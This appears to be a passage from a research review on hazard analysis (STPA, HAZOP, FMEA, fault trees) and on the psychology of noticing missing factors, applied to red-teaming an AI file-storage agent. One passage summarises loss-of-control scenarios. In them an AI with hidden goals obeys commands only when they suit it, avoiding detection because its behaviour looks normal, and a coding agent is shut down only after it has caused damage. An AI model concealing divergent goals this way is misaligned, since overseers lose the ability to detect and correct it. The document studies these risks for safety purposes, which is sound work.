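Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three kinds of AI system: a statistical model being developed in the Netherlands to predict sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system, and a text-to-image generator. They found that the steps carried over with a few adaptations, and wrote a guide called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) for people with no training in system safety.

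In PHASE, a process model is the controller's internal model of the environment, and the controller may be an algorithm, a person or an organisation. An analysis of the sepsis model could therefore include what a doctor believes a low score means. The evidence for PHASE consists of its authors' reflections on their own three analyses and comments from four people who tested a draft. This shows that analysts can use STPA on AI, but not that it helps them find more.

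Crombie and Byrne work at the Aerospace Corporation, which advises on space programmes. Their 2023 paper, *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, examines a language-processing system that reads managers' weekly reports. The system picks out bad news and flags any that looks similar for different customers, so that a person can check whether those customers share a problem.

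Crombie and Byrne's analysis covered 13 control structures. It produced 39 scenarios from controller failures, bad decision rules and unsafe inputs, 19 from process-model flaws and 25 from inadequate feedback. They give the total as 69, but the three figures add up to 83. Some scenarios may belong to more than one group, though they don't explain the difference in their slides. They also list 86 scenarios that involve no unsafe command, and the figures for those do add up. If 83 is right, process-model flaws and inadequate feedback account for 44 of the 83, or just over half.

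One of the hazards is a good example of an unstated assumption. The system can flag only what managers write down, and managers may leave out bad news. The sponsoring office gives managers guidance on what to report, and the feedback it receives is the number and source of the negative items. If that number falls, the office might conclude that customers have fewer problems, when managers have actually become more reluctant to report them.

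Under a strict reading of the handbook, a manager's silence would be a cause, and the hazard would be "the company overlooks a serious risk". The analysis found the problem anyway, and Crombie and Byrne used it to derive more than 100 possible safeguards. The slides do not show how many of these the staff would have thought of without STPA.

In research on loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, the most important false belief may be about the AI itself. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe one scenario in which a human controller is in charge of a system that contains an AI. The AI's goals differ from those that its designers intended and the controller assumes, and it obeys commands only when they do not interfere with its own goals. Barrett and colleagues class this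 as a failure of the controller's process model. Ordinary feedback may not correct the controller's false belief, because the AI would behave as expected as long as both sets of goals called for the same actions.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied an AI coding agent working inside a typical leading AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. In one scenario, a safety team orders the agent to be shut down only after the agent has done damage. The team may have known about the danger but lost time getting a decision approved, or the warning may have sat in a queue. In the first case, the team's process model was correct, so improving it would have made no difference.

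Carlucci and colleagues had to identify the controllers before they could study anyone's beliefs. Using a related method for reading early design documents, they found four control actions in the companies' published policies with no named controller. One was the authority to pause or restrict an AI's use. The documents also didn't specify the feedback or the process model for these actions. The researchers acknowledge that the companies may have assigned all four internally, but an outside red team can't ask what a controller takes for granted without knowing who the controller is.

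They also describe how a correct process model can suddenly become wrong. A company upgrades its coding agent but keeps the monitoring settings that suited the previous one. Nothing has broken, and the alerts arrive as usual. The unstated assumption is that the new agent will misbehave in the same ways as the old one.

### What the diagram leaves out

STPA's main weakness is that everything after step two depends on the diagram. If the analysts had left out the legal department, the diagram would not show the order to preserve files or the gap between the lawyers and the agent. The analysts could then check every command in the diagram and still miss the legal hold.

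Some omissions come from the kind of diagram STPA uses, which shows commands and information. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that it typically leaves out purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire might spread. In the Cruise accident, the car blocked part of the lidar's view, but an arrow from the lidar to the tracking software would still look complete.

The diagram can also leave out environmental influences. The handbook advises analysts to draw the system's boundary around the things its designers have some control over. The makers of the anti-theft device had no control over ferries, so a ferry would not appear in their diagram as a controller. They would have had to think of it as a context in which disabling a car is unsafe.

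Other omissions are deliberate. Barrett and colleagues excluded collusion between AI agents in different systems to keep their analysis manageable. They also say they know of no hazard analysis technique that is guaranteed to find every hazard. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts would probably draw different diagrams from the same documents. They used language models to draft their loss scenarios, which they describe as candidates rather than a complete list.

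Defenders of STPA can reply that the diagram is only a draft. According to Leveson and Thomas, analysts can begin with one controller, one command and one controlled process, then add to the diagram as later steps reveal gaps. If an unsafe command doesn't lead to any of the listed hazards, a hazard is probably missing. If nothing could correct a controller's false belief, the design needs another source of feedback. Some drawing mistakes do little harm. Analysts who mislabel a command as feedback will still consider what happens when it is late, because step four covers late feedback.

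This reply works reasonably well for the storage agent. Suppose the first diagram shows only the IT manager, the agent and the file store. In step four of the handbook, analysts consider what a controller believes about other controllers. This should lead them to ask who else gives orders about the company's files, and somebody may mention the lawyers. The analysts can then add the legal department and repeat the steps. The scenarios about the outdated list and the former employee could come only from this second round, because the first design had no list.

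But revision helps only if something prompts it. The question about other controllers is useful because it doesn't require anyone to have thought of legal holds already. As in a pre-mortem, though, someone taking part has to know the answer. The handbook's introduction claims that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development. The claim is most plausible for things the designers don't know but someone else in the company does.

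A red team can make some use of the differences between analysts' diagrams. Two groups could each draw the control structure without seeing the other's work, then compare diagrams to find any controllers or sources of feedback that one group left out.

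## Tests of whether hazard analysis finds omitted factors

The STPA Handbook claims that analysts have compared STPA with older methods on systems that had already had accidents the analysts did not know about, and that in some cases only STPA found the cause. If this is true, the comparisons are grade-three evidence. Few studies bear on this claim. Most are small, and most involve people who developed STPA or have worked with its developers.

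### The older methods

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is common in the chemical industry. A team goes through a design section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than" to each relevant quantity. The team might consider "no flow" in a pipe, for example, and ask what could cause it, what would happen next and whether the existing protection is good enough.

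Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's components. Analysts ask how each one could fail and what would follow. They then rate each failure for severity, likelihood and the chance of detecting it, to decide which to deal with first.

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. Analysts start with an accident and break it down into causes, joined by AND or OR, until they reach events that need no further explanation. They then look for the smallest sets of these events that would cause the accident. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile.

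The table shows how each method might begin with the storage agent.

| Method | Opening question | How a legal hold might come up |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | What if the reply is missing, late or from someone other than the owner? | "Other than" might lead someone to ask who else has a say |
| FMEA | How could the email system or the recycle bin fail? | With difficulty, because nothing has failed |
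| Fault tree | What could make the company lose a file it needs? | If someone lists legal duties among the reasons for needing a file |
| STPA | When is it dangerous to delete a file? | If someone lists legal duties among the dangerous contexts |

In theory, STPA has a clear advantage over FMEA in finding omitted factors, because it doesn't require anything to fail. Its advantage over a well-drawn fault tree is less obvious, since both methods still rely on someone to think of factors such as lawyers.

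### A hydrogen fire at a fertilizer plant

Leveson considers a study by Jamal and colleagues (2022) the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. The study concerns a fertilizer plant's carbon dioxide removal system, which has both automatic and human controls.

A hazard and operability (HAZOP) team analysed the system before the plant began operating. Its leaders had decades of experience, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The team produced 436 actions, mostly about alarms, procedures, control actions and interlocks (devices that block unsafe operations). But it missed a requirement to close a valve supplying seal gas whenever the methanator, one of the plant's reactors, shut down automatically. This omission contributed to a later hydrogen fire at the plant.

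An STPA team then analysed the same system. The HAZOP team had done its analysis before the fire, so the researchers told the STPA team nothing about the fire and gave it only general design information from before the plant started up. The STPA team could ask questions that arose from its analysis, but the answers also had to come from material of that period. Both teams included people with more than ten years' experience of their own method.

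According to Leveson, only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the incident and the corrections that followed it. The team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team, took less than half the time, and knew the system less well.

This supports the handbook's claim, and the flaw came from a real incident. The blinding also seems reasonable, although Leveson does not say whether the people who answered the STPA team's questions knew about the fire. Someone who knew could have unintentionally given a hint, for example by answering a question about the seal gas with unusual care.

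A more serious problem is that the choice of case favors STPA. The plant had its fire after the HAZOP team missed the requirement. If the team had caught it, the plant would probably have corrected the design and avoided the fire, leaving no accident to use as a test. The HAZOP team had therefore failed before the comparison began, and the STPA team could only match its result or do better.

Testing one method only on flaws that another method missed can be misleading, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that HAZOP and STPA are equally good, and that a team using either one finds 80% of the flaws in a design. Of 100 flaws, the HAZOP teams miss 20, which later cause incidents. Researchers then give the 20 systems to STPA teams. If the two methods' misses are unrelated, the STPA teams find 16 of the 20 flaws. The published comparison credits STPA with 16 flaws and HAZOP with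 none, although new HAZOP teams would also have found 16.

A defender of STPA could fairly reply that a flaw missed by both an expert team and a review is probably harder to find than most, so finding it is an achievement. The obvious check is to give the same documents to a second HAZOP team that has never heard of the fire, but Leveson does not mention such a check.

We also can't judge STPA's false alarms, because Leveson gives the number of HAZOP actions but not the number of STPA recommendations. Including the valve would be impressive if the STPA team made 50 recommendations, but if it made 2,000, the plant's engineers might never have got round to the valve. A large count proves little by itself, since the 436 HAZOP actions didn't include the requirement that mattered.

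The valve and the methanator were both parts of the plant, but the design lacked a rule connecting them. This omission is closer to the storage agent's mistake about restoring files than to its lack of legal holds. The fertilizer study is therefore good evidence that STPA can help people find missing connections between known parts, but weaker evidence that it can help them find factors that the design documents never mention.

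Jamal and colleagues also concluded more broadly that the HAZOP results did not adequately consider several factors, including operators' incorrect assumptions about the automation and designers' unvalidated assumptions about operators. These are unstated assumptions in the full sense. But Leveson's summary connects only the valve requirement to the fire, so it's unclear how many of the other factors would have caused harm.

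### A trial at the US nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted to know whether its staff could learn STPA well enough to review safety analyses based on it. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) describes the resulting seminars and workshops. The 59 staff members who attended ranged from summer hires to people with more than 20 years' experience.

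In one seminar, each participant spent a limited time applying STPA to a description of a real control system. In the workshops, randomly assigned groups of two to eight people analysed two real systems from the nuclear industry. All the systems contained flaws that professional teams using standard methods had overlooked and that had led to actual events. The participants did not know that there were any flaws or events until they had finished.

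Every group found real flaws that the original teams had missed or considered only superficially. This is encouraging, especially since most participants were beginners. The sessions were much shorter than the 80-hour course that Thomas gives as an example of extensive training.

But there was no comparison group using another method or no method. If every group succeeds, including pairs of beginners, STPA may be very effective, or the flaws may have been fairly easy for anyone to find with a fresh look. The selection problem from the fertilizer plant also applies here, because the organisers chose systems whose flaws the usual methods had missed. After the organisers revealed the flaws in the seminar exercise, participants also had good reason to expect more flaws in the workshops.

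Thomas doesn't report how many flaws each group found, how many it missed or how many of its concerns were groundless. The report also doesn't describe the flaws, beyond saying they were in the design, requirements and architecture of control systems. We therefore can't tell whether any group named a factor missing from the description it was given.

The organisers could have made the trial much more informative with little extra work. They already had random groups and real systems with known flaws. They could have asked half the groups to spend the same time on an ordinary design review instead of STPA, then had all the results scored by someone who did not know which method each group had used.

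### An experiment with 21 students

The University of Stuttgart experiment did have comparison groups. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA, each on a different system. The systems were a train door controller, TCAS (the aircraft collision warning device) and a car's anti-lock brakes. The groups rotated so that each technique was used once on every system.

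Before each task, the students had two hours of training in the technique. They then had up to two hours to list software safety requirements. For the train, one requirement might be that the doors stay closed while the train is moving. The table gives the averages over the three systems.

| Technique | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
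| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the share of the right answers that someone finds. They had no list of right answers, and instead divided the number of requirements from each technique by the total from all three. The three unrounded averages add up to exactly 1, so a requirement that two groups listed seems to have been counted twice. The measure therefore shows how long each list was compared with the others. It would not be affected by a requirement that all three groups overlooked, which is the kind of omission a red team most wants to know about.

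The second measure counts types of requirement, such as those for missing input, wrong output or missing feedback. It is harder to inflate by writing the same requirement in several ways. But the researchers took the types partly from a NASA guidebook and partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws. STPA leads analysts through those flaws, so it should do well on this measure. Even so, its lead over FMEA was only about seven percentage points.

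Students using STPA found, on average, a 36% larger share of the requirements than those using FMEA, but they also spent 23% more time, so much of the difference might disappear if both groups worked equally long. But the STPA groups used almost all of their two hours and might have found more with extra time. A few students already knew fault trees or FMEA from their studies, which would have helped the older techniques slightly.

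The researchers report statistically significant differences in effectiveness, with a p-value of 0.021 for STPA against FMEA. This is weak evidence because the 21 students produced only nine lists, three for each technique. Standard tests also assume that the results are independent, but the shares for each system add up to 1, so a long list from one group lowers the scores of the other two.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the experiment blind because the students did not know its hypotheses, which helps keep them from favouring a technique they think the researchers prefer. But there was no known flaw for the students to find, so this was not a blind test for a hidden flaw, and its results are grade one. The results suggest that beginners who use STPA write longer and somewhat more varied lists, and take more time.

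The extra time conflicts with the fertilizer study, where the STPA team took less than half as long as the HAZOP team. Experience most likely explains the difference, since the students had just learned the technique and the plant's analysts had used it for years. Leveson writes that comparisons in other industries have found STPA cheaper than standard techniques, particularly once analysts have training and experience. But the time needed also depends on how far a team takes the analysis, which neither study held constant.

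### How much depends on the analysts

Leveson objects to most published comparisons mainly because they compare HAZOP experts with STPA beginners. If STPA does badly in such a study, the beginners may have applied it badly. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the method harder to test, because defenders could blame any poor result on the analysts. To prevent this, someone has to define a competent analyst before the results are known.

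The NRC's staff had no criteria for judging whether the people who perform or check an STPA are qualified, and they suggested the agency's licensing of reactor operators as a possible model. They also wanted practical experience to learn how much the results depend on the analysts' competence.

Older methods have the same weakness. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a 2014 post to a system-safety mailing list, apparently by the safety researcher Peter Ladkin, describes several attempts to draw a fault tree for the same pressure vessel. The example came from a standard handbook on fault trees, and other specialists, including Leveson, published their own versions. In 2000 Ladkin's group produced a tree that the post calls obviously "more complete" than the earlier ones, though this is Ladkin's judgement of his own work. Still, if several specialists can disagree about the causes of one accident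 in a textbook example, a single team's fault tree for an AI agent is unlikely to be complete.

A direct test of STPA would be to give several teams the same system and compare their lists. The NRC workshops did this, and Thomas reports that teams of about four or more people produced the most consistent results. But the report doesn't quantify their agreement, so the teams' lists might have little in common beyond the most obvious unsafe control actions.

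Larger teams may do better partly because they are more likely to include someone who knows the system. When the NRC asked participants what had confused them, most of the confusion was about the systems they were analysing, and most participants found STPA itself clear. Thomas suggests giving people more background material or choosing participants who already know that type of system. Choosing such participants has a drawback for assumption red teaming, because they may share the designers' assumptions.

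Teams can also agree and be wrong. At Moerdijk, operators and designers wrongly agreed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. If every member of every team works in software, all the teams may produce the same list for the storage agent and leave legal holds off it. An assessor should therefore measure how much the teams agree separately from whether they find a flaw that somebody else has already confirmed.

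### Results that go against STPA

Most published comparisons of STPA with another method favour STPA, but the mailing-list post describes an exception. In 2010 the computer scientist Daniel Jackson used Alloy to analyse an example from a book by Leveson. Alloy is a language and tool for describing a design and automatically searching for cases that break its rules. According to the post, the Alloy analysis found some things that STPA had missed.

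This fits what each method is good at. Software like Alloy can check every combination of a model's terms up to a chosen size, which no team of people could do by hand. For the storage agent, it might find that a file can leave the recycle bin before its owner has a fair chance to object. It would still miss the legal hold, as would any search limited to the model's existing terms.

Jackson's result is no more neutral than the studies that favour STPA. Jackson led the development of Alloy, chose the example, and could see the published STPA analysis before starting. A 2014 case study by Leveson and colleagues, summarised by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, has the same problem in STPA's favour. It compared STPA with ARP 4761, a recommended safety assessment process for aircraft, on an aircraft's wheel brakes. The STPA analysis identified hazards that the ARP 4761 process had left out, particularly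 ones involving software, people and operations. Whoever goes second in such a comparison has an advantage, because they can see what the first analysts did and look elsewhere.

### The developers' role

Thomas, who wrote the STPA Handbook with Leveson, also wrote the NRC report with the regulator's staff. Leveson's reference for the fertilizer study appears to list Thomas as an author. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner published an STPA-based approach to software safety with Leveson in the same year as their experiment. These ties don't mean that the results are wrong, but developers usually have more reason to publish a success than a failure, so there could be failed comparisons that were never published.

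There are two good reasons to let a method's developers take part in early tests of it. Few other people can use a new method well, and blinding prevents much of the bias. For example, a developer who doesn't know about a hydrogen fire can't steer a team towards the valve involved. But blinding doesn't prevent bias in choosing the system or in deciding afterwards whether a vague concern counts as finding the flaw. Those decisions are best left to someone with no stake in the result, who should write down the scoring rule before any team begins.

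Some evidence may be independent of STPA's developers. Thomas cites as an example a 2013 report by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research organisation for the power industry. Thomas uses it to support the fairly modest claim that STPA *can* be more effective than FMEA and fault trees for hazards with systemic causes. The institute has since published guidance that helps companies use STPA.

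### Relying on one method

The NRC's staff liked STPA and thought it would complement their existing methods. But they were wary of using it to replace diversity, the common practice of giving a nuclear safety system a backup that works differently, so that a single mistake is less likely to disable both. If a company argued that it could leave out diversity because an STPA analysis had found all the significant hazards, the staff would want further evidence, because they believed current ways of verifying a system would not be adequate.

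The same caution makes sense for an AI agent. Suppose the storage company plans to cut the recycle bin's retention period from 30 days to one because an STPA analysis found no remaining danger. Keeping files for 30 days protects against mistakes that somebody notices in time, including those the analysis did not list and so cannot protect against. None of the studies so far gives the company a good estimate of how many mistakes the analysis missed.

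Combining methods should help when they miss different problems. The NRC participants considered STPA complementary to probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are, and pointed out that risk assessment has also uncovered design problems. In the fertilizer study, both teams found common physical problems such as a blocked valve, but the STPA team found more problems in the automation and in how people used it. For the storage agent, it might make sense to have one group do STPA and another do a HAZOP, with someone from the legal department in at least one group.

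## Evidence from devil's advocates, intelligence analysts and fault trees

All the engineering methods depend on somebody thinking of the missing factor. Psychologists have studied this step separately, including how well people notice that a list of dangers is incomplete and whether organised disagreement helps. Most of their experiments are short and many use students, but they usually have control groups, unlike the workshops at the US nuclear regulator.

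### A fault tree with missing branches

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment that used a fault tree of reasons a car might not start. The tree had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh labelled "All Other Problems". Students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused.

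Some students saw the full tree, while others saw a pruned tree with three of the six main branches removed. The researchers told everyone that the categories probably didn't cover all possibilities.

If people allow for what is missing from a fault tree, they should reassign the failures from the removed branches to "other". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports how many of these failures were reassigned by students and by professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience.

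| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have been | What "other" was | Share of removed failures that moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

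The last column is calculated from the three before it. For the first group, it is (14.0 − 7.8) / (46.8 − 7.8), or 16%. People attributed the remaining failures to the branches they could still see. For example, the first group of students blamed the battery for 43% of failures, while students with the full tree blamed it for 26%.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics allowed for 41% of the removed failures and students given the same pruned tree allowed for only 16%. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree, so the comparison is rough, and the mechanics still missed more than half of the removed failures.

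The "should have been" column uses the estimates of people who saw the full tree, because the researchers did not compare the answers with repair records. The experiment therefore shows that people's estimates are inconsistent, but not which are closer to the truth. A second study found the same pattern, and also that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start. An incomplete list of dangers can therefore make the whole system look safer.

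These experiments measure whether people notice that a list is incomplete. Participants didn't have to name the missing branches, and a mechanic who gave "other" too small a share could probably have named the starter motor if asked. Noticing the gap matters because people who think a list is nearly complete have little reason to keep looking.

This kind of underestimate could change what the storage agent does. In the earlier example, a harmless deletion scored 1 and losing a held file scored −500, so deleting a file raises the expected score only if the chance that it is under a hold is below 1 in 501, about 0.2%. Suppose the designers have never heard of legal holds but add an allowance for "any other reason to keep a file". If the true chance of such a reason is 1%, and they allow for only 16% of it, as the first group of students did, their estimate is 0.16%. The agent would still delete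 everything and lose as much as before.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If A and B are competing descriptions, and s(A) is how much evidence a person sees for A, then

judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

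If A can happen in two separate ways, A₁ and A₂, then s(A) is usually less than s(A₁) + s(A₂). Listing the ways something could happen ("unpacking" it) therefore makes it seem more likely.

Suppose a designer assigns support of 6 to "nobody needs this file" and 2 to "somebody needs it". The designer then judges the chance that somebody needs it to be 2/8, or 25%. A colleague unpacks "somebody" into an owner on leave (1), a teammate (1.5), the tax accountant (1) and the lawyers (0.5). The support for "somebody needs it" is now 4 and the judged chance is 4/10, or 40%, although nobody has learned anything new about the file.

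Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect in doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians at Stanford. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last an average of 50%. The other half had a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, though logically this should match the first group's 50%. The probability given to gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

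The effect also influenced decisions. The researchers told 148 medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named four other conditions.

This happens partly because a longer list reminds people of things they had overlooked, but attention matters too. In another of the experiments, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv considered a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, which covered every possibility from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The four average estimates added up to 164% rather than 100%, and each was higher than the frequency in the medical literature. None of these doctors can have forgotten that the patient might live longer or die sooner, but they gave extra weight to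 the outcome they were asked about.

So a red team can't assume that a longer list leads to better estimates. Once someone mentions legal holds, the whole team may start to overrate them.

*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) adds that neither memory nor attention can fully explain why people's probability estimates change when someone redraws the categories. People seem to start by giving every category the same probability, then adjust too little. On the full car tree, the three removed branches and "other" would together start at 4/7, or 57%. On the pruned tree, "other" is one of four categories, so it would start at 25%. In the paper's five studies, the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

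Later work supports the main finding. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also used pruned fault trees and found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, though they still didn't adjust fully. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated a related 2003 experiment on how categories affect probability judgments, using a study plan reviewed in advance. The results supported the effect, but it depended more on context than expected.

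### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Management researchers have mostly compared two ways of organising disagreement. A devil's advocate criticises a plan without having to propose another. In dialectical inquiry, one side builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the group then debates the two. Researchers usually use an expert's unchallenged recommendation as the baseline for both.

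Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an unchallenged recommendation, but the evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. Valacich and Schwenk later summarized past research more favorably in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, writing that both techniques improved group performance.

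A group can make a better decision without finding an unstated assumption, but a few of the experiments also scored the assumptions that groups identified. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan reported in 1986 that dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the reverse with 25 groups working on a complex planning task, and the devil's advocacy groups took longer to finish. Because these results conflict, a red team has no good reason to prefer either technique. An assumption that scored well may also be one that the planners already knew about.

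The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that playing a role could replace real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of two experiments that Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001. Each participant discussed a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. The participant favoured low compensation, and two of the others agreed. In one condition the third person agreed as well. In the others that person argued for high compensation, either as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate appointed by the experimenter. Both used identical arguments, so any difference in their effect had to come from what the participant believed about the person making them.

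The researchers then asked participants to list their thoughts about the case. They counted the thoughts and noted whether each was the participant's own or repeated what others had said. People who heard a devil's advocate mainly thought of more support for their original view, and did not explore other views as people did after hearing sincere dissent.

The second experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. It included three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned position, one whose opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, so being assigned the role made even an advocate who believed the argument less effective.

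These results are compatible with Schwenk's, because Schwenk compared devil's advocates with no challenge, while Nemeth compared them with sincere dissenters. An assigned critic may be better than none and still worse than someone who really disagrees. But Nemeth didn't count missing factors in either outcome. Nemeth also fixed the arguments in advance, which removed the main practical advantage a real dissenter may have, knowing something the others don't.

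Research on "hidden profiles" deals with that kind of knowledge. In a hidden profile, each member of a team has a different clue, and the team can identify the best option only by combining them. *Uncovering hidden profiles* notes that teams often fail to bring out such information. Experiments suggest that groups do better when their members disagree before the discussion, even if none of them starts out favouring the best option. A red team is in a similar position if one member knows about legal holds and another knows how the agent picks files. Unlike the teams in these experiments, though, a red team may not have all the clues it needs.

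### Two techniques from intelligence agencies

The Key Assumptions Check resembles the second step of assumption-based planning. According to the US government's *Tradecraft Primer* (2009), analysts write down their current conclusion and every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for it to hold. They then ask why each premise must be true, how confident they are in it, and what could undermine it. They keep only the premises that the conclusion needs.

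The primer illustrates this with the sniper attacks around Washington, DC, in 2002. Investigators were looking for a lone white man in a white van, but the attackers were two Black males in a blue car. A check might have led investigators to treat the van and the lone gunman as possibilities instead of facts. But investigators were already considering the type of vehicle and the number of attackers. They had the wrong values for these, just as the storage agent was wrong to believe that a restore always works. The example was written years after the arrests, and it is not evidence that the check would have uncovered a variable nobody had considered.

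Researchers have done more to test Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer developed the method at the CIA to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Analysts list the possible explanations and the evidence, then rate each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. They favour the explanation with the least evidence *against* it, check how much their conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence, and note what future events would change their minds.

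Suppose an analyst uses ACH to decide why an owner has not answered the storage agent's email.

| Evidence | Nobody needs the file | The owner is on leave | The owner filters out the emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file has gone unopened for 200 days | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The owner has not replied | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The owner logged in this morning | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

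The last row counts against the idea that the owner is on leave. A legal hold would be consistent with all three rows, but nothing in the table would lead an analyst to add a column for it. Analysts using ACH are supposed to consider every explanation at the start, and critics complain that the method doesn't make clear how to choose them.

### Trials with intelligence analysts

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a test of the method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, most of them fairly new to the job. Half received a half-day of ACH training and used it, while the rest worked however they liked.

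The task was to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew how large each tribe was and how common each of 12 characteristics was in it. Bayes' theorem gives a 46% chance that he belonged to the Conda tribe and a 31% chance that he belonged to the next most likely one.

ACH made little difference to accuracy. Nine of the 25 trained analysts picked the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts whose answers the researchers could score. Only three trained analysts took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 untrained analysts. Only five trained analysts based their conclusion just on the evidence against each tribe, as ACH requires.

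The training did have some benefits. Of the trained analysts, 23 used all 12 pieces of evidence, compared with 17 of the others, and 15 tested how sensitive their conclusion was, compared with one of the others. But the materials listed all 12 pieces of evidence and all four tribes, so the analysts had no opportunity to discover a fifth tribe.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities from the same experiment and found that the trained group's probabilities were less consistent with one another and marginally less accurate. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) gave 227 people evidence of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work, and found no advantage for ACH in the coherence of their judgements. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias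 in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) studied the layout of the ACH table and found that it did not reduce confirmation bias.

Even experiments about gathering information tend to give participants a set of options to choose from. In Maegherman, Ask and colleagues' *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, 191 law students could ask six questions about a criminal case but had to choose them from a list of 24.

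Kretz and colleagues ran the trial most relevant to missing factors, which Dhami and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work. In it, 27 junior engineers used ACH or one of two other techniques, and those using ACH did not consistently come up with more hypotheses. This is grade-one evidence against ACH as a way of finding new explanations, and it is weak because the groups were small and some engineers in the other groups may have used ACH anyway.

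Two broader assessments are somewhat more favorable to structured techniques. In 2016, Artner, Girven and Bruce reported for RAND that US agencies did not systematically evaluate the techniques they taught. In a sample of intelligence reports, those that used structured techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes. That is also grade one, and analysts may be more likely to use the techniques on questions with many possible outcomes. Stephen Coulthart's 2017 review of 12 core techniques found that conflict between analysts tended to improve their work, while face-to-face collaboration tended to make them less creative. It also found more support for weighing evidence than for ACH's central idea of seeking evidence against a hypothesis.

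### Using these results to challenge an agent's world model

Most of the ACH trials tested how people choose between given options, so their disappointing results don't show that ACH is useless to a red team. It may still help after an agent has done something strange and several explanations are available. The fault-tree and medical experiments are more relevant to finding a missing factor, because the researchers deliberately left something out. But they used cars and diseases that the participants knew about. Challengers facing an unfamiliar company will probably find it harder to notice what is missing.

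The results give fairly good reason to have challengers write their own lists before they see the designers' list. Students, mechanics and physicians all gave too little weight to what was missing from a list, even when warned that it was incomplete. Dewar's advice to show outsiders the planners' list has this problem, even though he invites them to add to the list. A red team could get the benefits of both approaches by collecting the outsiders' own lists before showing them the designers' list. The evidence for this order is indirect, however, because none of these experiments tested whether people name more missing factors when they write their own lists first.

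Coulthart's review moderately supports writing alone before a discussion, which is already part of a pre-mortem. Writing alone first also gives the organiser a record of who disagreed before the group began to settle on one view.

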